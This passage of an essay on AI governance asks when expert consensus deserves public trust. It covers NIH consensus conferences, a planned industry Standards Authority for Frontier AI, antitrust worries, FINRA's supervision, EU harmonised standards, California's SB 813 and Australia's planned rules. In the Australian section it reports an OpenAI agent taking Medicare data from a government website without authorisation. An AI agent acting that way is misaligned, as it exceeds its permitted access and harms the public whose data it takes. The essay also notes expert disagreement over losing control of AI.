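Some of the experts publicly accept Estlund's point. The Dumfries House Principles include the line "Technical power confers no right to govern" (Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said at the launch that deep questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone" (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). King Charles has no better claim to settle those questions than technologists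 do. He acknowledged robust disagreements during the confidential talks, but the public can't weigh them without knowing who objected to what.

### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

The third premise is true only of some agreements. In "When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?" (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller pointed out that researchers may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy. He argued that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gave three conditions for this.

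- The evidence is varied, and the different kinds seem to support the same conclusion.
- The experts share standards. They mean the same things by the same words and make the same basic assumptions about evidence.
- The experts are socially diverse, for example in their politics, sex and employers.

Each condition makes a rival explanation for agreement less likely. Suppose three companies agree that their models can't help an amateur make a nerve agent. If all three used the same multiple-choice test, a flaw in the test could explain the agreement. That explanation is much less likely if one company used the test, another watched amateurs attempt harmless steps in a laboratory, and the third studied records of attempted misuse. Shared standards rule out merely verbal agreement, like that of the five firms that settled on "acceptable" risk. Diversity makes it less likely that everyone agreed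 because they all stood to gain.

The conditions can conflict. A nurse, a software engineer and a lawyer are a more diverse group than three engineers, but they may mean different things by "failure" and take weeks to notice. Outsiders also can't apply Miller's test unless they know who took part and what evidence the group used.

Agreement among competing companies is better evidence on some questions than on others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each like a test on which its own models do well, so if all three accept the same test for hacking skills, it probably doesn't favour one of them much. But all three would prefer light penalties for breaking the rules, so their agreement that light penalties are enough is poor evidence that they are.

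Agreement within a company is less informative to outsiders if staff are afraid to disagree. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). OpenAI may have had good grounds for firing them. But if their colleagues concluded that objecting is risky, the company's later statements about what its experts believe are weaker evidence.

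### Medical consensus conferences

Between 1977 and 2013, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the U.S. government's medical research agency, held more than 100 consensus conferences to turn expert agreement into guidance. At each one, a panel with no declared side in the dispute heard researchers present their evidence for about two days. The panel then wrote a statement, often working late into the night, and presented it the next day.

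The philosopher Miriam Solomon studied these conferences in a series of articles and in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015). She found that they seldom resolved a scientific controversy. Researchers had usually reached a consensus beforehand, so in practice the conferences served to persuade ordinary doctors. The neutral panel and the public hearings made the statement more persuasive by making it look objective, but they added little to what researchers already knew.

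For example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified the bacterium behind most stomach ulcers in 1982. In 1994, an NIH conference recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The recommendation probably did a lot of good, because many doctors were still prescribing drugs that only reduced stomach acid. But doctors could trust it because of twelve years of experiments, not because a panel had met for three days.

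In January 1997, the panel at a conference on mammograms concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending regular screening to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. Two members disagreed in a minority report. The director of the National Cancer Institute criticised the conclusion, and the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution supporting screening. By the end of March, the institute was recommending mammograms every one to two years for women in their forties. The panel had followed its procedure, but that didn't settle the scientific question or protect its advice from political pressure.

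AI committees often have to work in conditions more like those of 1997 than 1994, because companies need rules before researchers have settled how to measure the dangers. If such a committee reaches full agreement in three days, outsiders should ask why. The members may have heard an unusually good argument, or they may have agreed because they were running out of time.

### Committees of like-minded people

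Americans disagree deeply about abortion, euthanasia and who should pay for health care, yet ethics commissions often reach a consensus on such subjects. In "Consensus Formation: The Creation of an Ideology" (2002), the bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. argued that commissions can agree because whoever appoints them chooses members with similar outlooks, and that the resulting consensus makes one side's morality look like neutral expertise.

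Simple arithmetic shows why the charge is plausible. If 30 percent of the public thought that nobody should build frontier models, a committee of 12 people chosen by lot would have only a 1.4 percent chance (0.7<sup>12</sup>) of including nobody who held that view. An all-expert committee isn't a random sample, so the absence of such a member doesn't prove that anyone rigged it. But without one, the committee's agreement to let companies build these models is no evidence that the public agrees.

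Engelhardt's explanation doesn't fit every case. The commission on human experiments that Benjamin describes included Catholics and humanists, who agreed on recommendations for different reasons. Experts may also be like-minded because the evidence convinced them. A panel on smoking can be fair without including a doctor who denies that smoking causes cancer.

His charge is strongest when the members agree about values, or when they already agreed before seeing the evidence. A committee could answer it by publishing who chose the members, what those members had previously said on the subject, and which likely objectors it invited.

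### The International AI Safety Report

Experts can agree on a text without pretending to agree on everything in the field. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Its leader is Yoshua Bengio, who also helped chair the drafting of the EU code. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

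The 2026 edition covers several questions on which experts disagree. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others expect lower employment and wages. Experts also differ greatly over how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. Readers can learn from this what evidence might settle each dispute, which they couldn't learn from a phrase like "AI may affect employment".

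The report "does not make specific policy recommendations" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). It avoids Estlund's objection because its authors offer knowledge and leave the decisions to governments. Its contributors also come from more than one kind of organisation. Australian contributors to a November 2025 update included the Gradient Institute, Good Ancestors Policy and an expert from the national science agency.

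The report provides evidence but sets no limits, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to release a model with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Even a text confined to evidence reflects some choices about what matters. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and so gives less space to harms from older systems. But readers who dislike that focus can look elsewhere, which is harder with a standard that everybody has to follow.

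### Plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go further, because its founders want it to set requirements. Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, made the first prominent public proposal for a frontier AI standards body on 14 July 2026. He suggested a body led by the United States and modelled on FINRA, rather than a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

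Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint body when Amodei called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told the three companies to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved.

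On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. Most other accounts repeat this story, which relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI had confirmed nine days earlier that the three were working on such a body, but that doesn't confirm the story's details.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned functions:

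- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining what the labs' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The third could fill a gap. Such a body might have decided, for instance, whether Anthropic's revised policy on pausing is compatible with the promise it made in Seoul. But Anthropic would be a founder of the body judging it. The fourth has a similar problem, because companies would help decide who is qualified to audit them.

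Members of the working group disagree about whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, and some members think it has too few resources to do it thoroughly.

It is also unclear who would belong. Li reports that the authority isn't expected to evaluate Meta and many developers of open models at first, but its standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models it evaluates, so its founders could set rules for competitors that had no part in writing them.

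The working group has considered candidates from both American parties for the top jobs. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. This range counters a charge of party bias but doesn't address Engelhardt's broader worry, because the people choosing come from the companies the authority would assess.

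The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator reported a launch in October, but no reliable source supports this, so in early December the authority was best treated as a plan. There is no published account of who would pay for it. Member companies are the obvious source, and if three of them supplied most of the budget, each could threaten to leave when a decision went against it.

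The Accord's January deadline is consistent with this, but it is only weak evidence about the authority's progress. It commits the signatories, including all three founders, to internal standards rather than those of a joint body.

### The charge of a cartel

Cohere, the Canadian developer that endorsed the Paris Call, has reportedly raised the charge of a "cartel", a group of companies that agree to limit competition. The founders could limit competition in two ways.

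The authority's standards could make it expensive for newcomers to enter the market. Suppose it required a $20 million audit for every new model. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of it on each audit, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Even if the audit were an excellent idea, it might still protect the authority's founders from competition.

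They could also agree to slow down together. In the earlier example of two firms, each with a finished model, both did better when a binding rule made them wait six months. But their customers would get a useful product six months late, and a judge looking only at the delay couldn't tell whether the firms were preventing a catastrophe or avoiding a race they found tiring and expensive.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes the second danger a practical problem for the companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration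 And Antitrust*. He also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Ferguson serves an administration that has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation, so he has his own reasons to distrust companies that ask for rules. His agency is also investigating several of them (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). People outside his political camp have doubts too. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

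Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* confirms that plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. This is only an allegation, and it concerns the slowdown rather than the authority. The newsletter suggests that the Accord's provision for regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, but a one-page voluntary document seems unlikely to stop a private plaintiff.

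Most of the authority's planned work may not need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. A rule for reporting stolen models looks a lot like such sharing, but an agreement on release dates doesn't, and Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development. The companies could reduce the suspicion considerably by keeping the authority out of decisions about release dates, but they would lose the most direct way to slow a race.

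### What the companies can reply

The founders can reply that nobody else knows enough to write these standards. They have the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong. Government testers see some of this, but if the working group is right, CAISI can't examine frontier models thoroughly.

This is a good reason for governments to listen to the companies, but a weaker reason to let them decide, because knowing the facts doesn't give them the authority to make the decision. Their advantage is also partly their own doing. A company that keeps its incident records secret can't very well exclude outsiders for not knowing what is in them. If CAISI has too few staff, Congress could give it more.

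The founders can also reply that the government asked them to agree first. If the White House did say this, they can hardly be blamed for talking to one another, and critics who call the whole effort a private plot are being unfair. But the White House asked for consensus in the industry, which includes Meta and Nvidia, and their chief executives had opposed the earlier plan. Under the ISO/IEC test, a chair would have to consider whether this was sustained opposition from an important part of the concerned interests, and an agreement among three companies doesn't settle that.

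The White House also described industry consensus as a step that would come before government involvement. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable. If that happens, officials could review what the companies wrote. Otherwise, companies that were asked to prepare a proposal will in effect have permission to carry it out.

The best defence of a private authority may be that the alternative is nothing. Congress is moving slowly, models are improving quickly, and a private authority could start checking auditors' qualifications next year. Even imperfect checks might catch a dangerous flaw. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law" and that only weeks now separate generations of models. That pace also supports the companies' case,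 since few legislatures can pass a law in weeks. But a private body could make a law seem less necessary. Li quotes a similar doubt from someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry safety group. That person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

### FINRA and the agency above it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. Hassabis and the three companies chose a serious model in FINRA, but a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it closely.

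FINRA has to submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and generally has to approve them before they take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join FINRA, so a firm can't escape a strict rule by resigning. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

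The authority, as the companies now plan it, would have no such supervisor, and nobody has explained what it could do to a member that broke its rules. If membership is voluntary, a company facing a costly decision could leave. The authority would resemble FINRA mainly in being private and industry-funded.

American courts take the supervision seriously. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without that review.

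FINRA's history also shows how an industry can fail to police itself. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, the dealers almost never used odd eighths such as three-eighths or five-eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996, the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police these dealers and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

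The SEC's supervision hadn't prevented the problem, so supervision by an agency wouldn't be enough to make an AI version of FINRA safe. But the two economists could work out what was happening because dealers' prices were public, and the SEC then had the power to act. An outsider who suspected that AI companies had agreed to overlook a kind of flaw would need comparable records and an authority that could act on them.

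### Signs of expert advice

People outside a standards body usually can't repeat its experiments, but four signs are especially useful for telling whether it is offering advice they can check or relying on its own standing.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | It cites its evidence | It explains proposed rules in public filings | None announced |
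| Recorded dissent | It describes disputes among experts | The SEC publishes outside comments | None announced |
| Outside appeal | Not needed, because it gives no orders | To the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
| Cost to the authors | Small, because it requires nothing | Members risk fines and expulsion | Unknown until it publishes rules |

Published reasons are useful only if someone could show that they are wrong. "Our experts consider six weeks sufficient" is only an appeal to the experts' authority. If the standard instead reports that in 40 tests no serious flaw first appeared after week five, a university laboratory can check that claim, and a developer whose model behaves differently has grounds to object.

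The two panel members who wrote the minority report in 1997 let readers see which part of the evidence the panel had disagreed about. A standards body could do the same by printing each unresolved objection beside the clause it concerns. This would also protect employees who disagree with their companies, provided they could object anonymously. A body may have no recorded dissent because it persuaded everyone, so the absence of dissent matters most when the evidence is thin.

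An appeal has to go to someone whom the people who wrote the standard didn't appoint and can't dismiss. It should be open to people the standard affects as well as to companies. For example, a non-member hospital that learns of a flaw in a model should be able to challenge the auditor who passed the model. To stop companies from using appeals to delay a rule, the standards body could hear each objection once and keep the rule in force in the meantime.

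Rules that burden the companies writing them are harder to fake than the other three signs. If the authority's first standard requires only tests that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already run, outsiders will learn little about whether these founders put safety ahead of their own interests. Outsiders will have better evidence if the standard delays a founder's launch or makes a founder report an incident it would rather have kept quiet. But a burden on the founders isn't enough, as the $20 million audit shows, because a company may gladly accept a rule that hurts its competitors more. The better sign is a rule that is hard on the founders but easy for a newcomer to meet, such as a duty to publish all serious incidents, which falls most heavily on companies with the most users.

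## How standards gain or lack public authority

Legislatures have a better claim than a company-run standards body to decide how much danger the public must accept. Many legislatures try to pass on some of that authority by giving legal effect to a text someone else wrote, much as American law does for FINRA's rules.

### From voters to the finished text

The case for lending authority in this way runs in steps.

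1. The public elects lawmakers.
2. Lawmakers fix the aim, for example that hiring software must not discriminate.
3. A committee fills in the technical detail needed to achieve it.
4. Officials check the committee's text against the aim before it takes effect.

If every step works, the committee only carries out a decision that elected representatives made, so its members do not need to be elected, any more than an engineer does to design a bridge that parliament has voted to build.

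Toy safety comes close to this ideal. In the EU's 2009 directive on toys, lawmakers limited how much lead may leach out of a toy. The committee that wrote the European standard EN 71-3 decided how a laboratory should measure the lead, including which acid to use to imitate a child's stomach.

Elections can fail to give standards public authority for two reasons, though both apply to most laws and so don't count against standards in particular. First, the people who vote may not be the people at risk. A Moroccan engineer looking for work in Lyon can't vote in France, though hiring software there may reject her. Second, few Europeans choose a member of parliament for her views on software testing.

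Lawmakers can also set an aim that is too vague for a standards committee to carry out. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or marks exams. Developers must reduce the risks of these systems until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't state how much risk is acceptable.

Officials may approve a bad standard because they have too few experts to recognize its flaws, or because rejecting it would leave companies with nothing to follow. The most serious failure happens when the committee writing the standard settles what looks like a technical detail but is a question lawmakers should have answered.

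### When the detail decides who gets hurt

Software that helps authorities decide whether to grant or withdraw welfare benefits is high-risk under the Act. Such a system might flag suspicious claims in two groups, one of which has twice as much fraud as the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 400 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 320 | 160 |
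| Honest claimants flagged | 480 | 490 |
| Share of flagged people who are honest | 60 percent | 75 percent |

One engineer could call this system fair because it catches 80 percent of the fraud in each group and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest people in each. Another could call it unfair because a flagged person from group B is much more likely to be innocent than one from the other group.

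To bring group B's figure down to 60 percent without missing more fraud, the system could flag only 240 honest people there. That is about 2.4 percent of them, so honest people in group A would face twice the risk of a false accusation. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when two groups have different rates of fraud, any system that makes mistakes can't treat them equally on all three measures.

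A standard that tests for bias has to say which kind of equality matters most. Measurement can't settle that, and a law that forbids discrimination doesn't either. If the committee chooses, it makes a decision that, under the delegation argument, belongs to lawmakers. Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* describes the result as governance in which "technical norms substitute for political decision-making".

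Legislatures often leave value judgments to others, which could be used to defend leaving them to standards committees. Judges, for example, decide what counts as "reasonable" care, and few people think this undemocratic. But judges hear both sides in public, give reasons, and can be reversed by a higher court or a new law. A standards committee that worked the same way would have a better claim to make such judgments.

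EU law also limits delegation. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about bodies that ran a scrap metal scheme, the European Court of Justice held that institutions could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to outside bodies, but not wide discretion. Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to standards, since companies are formally free to ignore them. Deciding which innocent people should bear the greater risk of an investigation seems to involve much more discretion than deciding how to measure lead, which looks like a clearly defined task.

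### How a European standard acquires legal effect

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards.

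After JTC 21 finishes a standard and the national bodies approve it, the Commission checks whether it meets the request and the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance applies only after this citation, and only to the parts of the Act the standard covers. A regulator can still show that a company following the standard broke the law, but must produce the evidence.

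A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance in some other way. Few small companies will want to, because they would have to design their own tests and persuade a regulator that the tests are good enough. Unver therefore concludes that such standards have the force of regulation in practice. Companies that sell some biometric systems, such as software for identifying faces in a crowd, can assess their own compliance if they have fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor.

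### Who sits on JTC 21

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies. About 9 percent came from civil society.

The standards bodies reasonably reply that national standards bodies cast the votes, not the experts who draft the text. Those votes are weighted by population, so Microsoft can't outvote Denmark by sending more staff. But each national body forms its position in its own committee, where companies also sit and usually have the most time to spare. The experts also settle most of a text before anyone votes on it.

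European consumer groups and trade unions can send representatives to JTC 21, partly at the EU's expense. These representatives can comment on drafts but cannot vote. The AI Act requires everyone involved in standard-setting to seek a balanced representation of interests, but it does not define balance. Unver finds that in practice participation by civil society and affected communities is "limited, uneven and often resource-dependent", and that discussions focus on feasibility and market needs.

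A headcount of the people who wrote a standard can't show that the standard is bad. A company's cryptographer may know best how to protect a model's files, and it hardly matters who pays her. It matters much more who pays the people choosing between the two kinds of fairness in the benefits example, because the firms selling the software would probably prefer whichever test their products already pass. Unver wants citizens without technical training to take part. They could answer the fairness question as well as any engineer once someone showed them the table.

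### What officials can refuse

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, cite only part of it, or withdraw the citation later. Under Article 41 of the Act, it can write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or don't do enough to protect fundamental rights. A company that follows those specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard.

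National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, but they must argue that it fails to meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides. Where the law requires only "acceptable" risk, such a failure is hard to show because almost any level of risk the standards committee chooses could qualify.

The Commission can refuse to recognise a committee's standard, which makes this arrangement better than a purely private authority, over which officials have no such power. But the Commission mostly exercises this control at the end, when companies are waiting and a refusal would waste two or three years of work. It could correct the committee more easily at the start, by stating in its request which questions of value the experts should leave open.

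### Standards that arrived late

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, they agreed on unusual measures to speed up the work. JTC 21 could publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote, and a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for comment at the end of that month. Unver reports that several core standards were still under development in 2026.

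These shortcuts take away countries' chance to reject late changes, and a small drafting group can hear fewer objections than a large one. But if the work had stayed slow, companies would have had to obey the law without knowing what it required.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, up to a final deadline. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and welfare, and the later one is for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys.

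Elected lawmakers voted for the delay, so they can be held accountable for it. But the delay still shows how much a committee can influence a law without anyone intending it. The Commission could have used its power to write common specifications, but officials probably could not have drafted them for ten subjects faster than the experts. Someone who loses her benefits in early 2027 because software wrongly flagged her will have to rely on older laws about discrimination and data protection, because the high-risk duties will not yet apply.

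### Gravel, toys and the status of standards

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice determine what harmonised standards mean for people who had no part in writing them. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin, using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells, and the building cracked. Elliott sued, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for crushed stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret a standard written by a private organisation.

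In October 2016, the EU Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard "forms part of EU law". It reasoned that the law's essential requirements strictly govern what the standard may contain, that the Commission starts, manages and monitors the work, and that the standard has legal effects only after it is cited in the Official Journal.

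Those reasons resemble the delegation argument and have the same weakness. The law on building products required the standard to serve aims that an engineer could recognise, such as preventing floors from collapsing. If a standard for AI decides what "acceptable" means, the law constrains it much less, and the Court's description fits it less well. The ruling was also about interpreting standards, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Court could invalidate one.

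The Court also limited how far meeting a standard protects a seller. An Irish court didn't have to treat compliance with the standard as proof that the stone was good enough to satisfy a sales contract. Similarly, a hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool might win its case even though the tool met every harmonised standard, if the contract or national law required more.

The other case was about public access to the standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American charity that publishes legal texts, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's ruling. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people need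 to be able to find out what the law requires, so the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

A parent can therefore ask for the standard her child's exam-marking software is supposed to meet and read it for free. She might find that it requires tests of average accuracy but not of accuracy for pupils with dyslexia. But the Court didn't abolish the standards bodies' copyright or order anyone to post the texts online. ISO and IEC also sued the Commission in 2024 over the release of standards that incorporate theirs. They have a practical reason to worry, because sales of standards help pay for the committees that write them. If sales fell, the committees might depend even more on companies that can afford to send staff.

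Free access to a standard doesn't give anyone a say in its text, but it makes objections possible, because people can't criticise a committee's choice between two tests for bias if they don't know the committee made it.

### California approves the auditors

Californian lawmakers started close to the European model and moved away from it. The first versions of SB 813, a bill on outside assessment of AI, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify models. A certificate would have given a developer a complete defence if someone sued over an injury. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An analysis by the California Assembly describes the plan that followed, in which a state commission would itself write minimum and advanced safety standards.

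A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI. The state decides which auditors are competent, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so the auditors largely decide how models are tested.

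Developers do not have to hire an auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If a patient sues because a model misread her scan, the developer can tell the court about a successful audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The patient can still argue that the auditor used a poor test, and the court can agree.

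This modest legal effect is appropriate because auditors choose the tests privately. Their choice would be a weak reason to deny an injured person compensation, and under SB 813 it doesn't have to be one. The drawback is that careless companies, which most need an audit, can decline one.

The agency can suspend or end an auditor's recognition, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misleading report. Auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Each year, they must give the agency and the legislature a summary of their methods. They can black out trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

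The law gives industry and AI safety experts a stronger role than the public in identifying standards. The agency must set up working groups to help identify them, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. Consumer groups and trade unions are only among those the agency should consult "as appropriate", so a working group could meet the law's requirements without including any patients or job applicants.

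AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade site CIO Dive. An earlier text of the bill also gave people a way to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. SB 813 alone provides no such route.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (CalMatters). Each company writes its own requirements, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it breaks them. The state can therefore enforce the requirements, but the public has no influence over how demanding they are.

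Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains. Compulsory audits close a gap in SB 813, which lets companies choose not to be tested. But a compliance audit can only be as demanding as the text it checks against, so if a developer has promised little, its auditor can truthfully report compliance every year.

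### Australia plans to write the rules itself

The Australian government wants public officials to draft its AI standards. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that a new Office of AI in his department would write national standards, with a bill expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth reports in *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future* that the office will consult industry and Australia's trading partners.

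A breach by an OpenAI agent then made safety more urgent. On 18 June, the agent had taken information without authorisation from a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response (Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

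On 10 November, the government promised to make safety duties for frontier developers mandatory and to propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
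- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as technology changes.

The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models, and the regulator would impose the penalties (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

This plan gives voters the most direct influence over the text, because ministers who answer to parliament direct the people drafting it, and parliament can amend the bill. Its weakness so far is its content. The government hasn't defined a frontier company, a serious risk or an incident, or said what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties will be. A developer that wanted to comply would learn more today from the EU's code of practice, whose drafters had far less authority.

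Government drafting doesn't guarantee independence either. When Albanese announced the Office of AI, the Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that it would have no legal powers and that the prime minister had offered "a single door in his office" (SBS). The proposed regulator would partly address his complaint. But an office that consults mainly industry and trading partners could hear the same views as JTC 21, with fewer formal rules about whose objections it must answer.

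An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested ways to strengthen public control. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), its final report makes 46 recommendations, including a standing parliamentary committee on AI and evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. That is sensible for a country where little frontier training takes place, but officials whom Australians can't remove would do much of the checking.

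The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people capable of testing these models would come from. If the institute can't recruit them, it may have to rely on tests the developers designed. Private standards could also regain influence through the courts. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reforms, and one suggestion is to make it an offence for a company not to take "reasonable steps" to prevent its model from causing harm. A judge deciding what was reasonable would probably look at what the industry had agreed on.

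### Who can overrule and who can object

| | Who writes the requirements | Who can overrule them | Who can challenge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Experts on JTC 21, subject to votes by national standards bodies | The Commission, by refusing or withdrawing citation | Governments and the European Parliament, by formal objection; parties to a court case, over interpretation |
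| California's SB 813 | Auditors propose their own tests | A state agency, by refusing or ending recognition | Anyone suing over harm can dispute what the audit proves |
| Australia's planned standards | The Office of AI | Parliament, when it votes on the bill | Not yet settled |

Australia's parliament will keep its control only if it also has a say in later versions. Under the sixth duty, companies are expected to follow updated standards, and if the Office of AI could change the numbers on its own, a vote in 2027 would give little authority to a limit set in 2029. Either house can usually strike down a regulation that ministers have made, so the government could issue updates as regulations. The EU could similarly require the Commission, before it cites an AI standard, to publish the value choices in it and give the European Parliament a fixed period to reject them. Parliament can already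 reject some of the Commission's own rules in this way.
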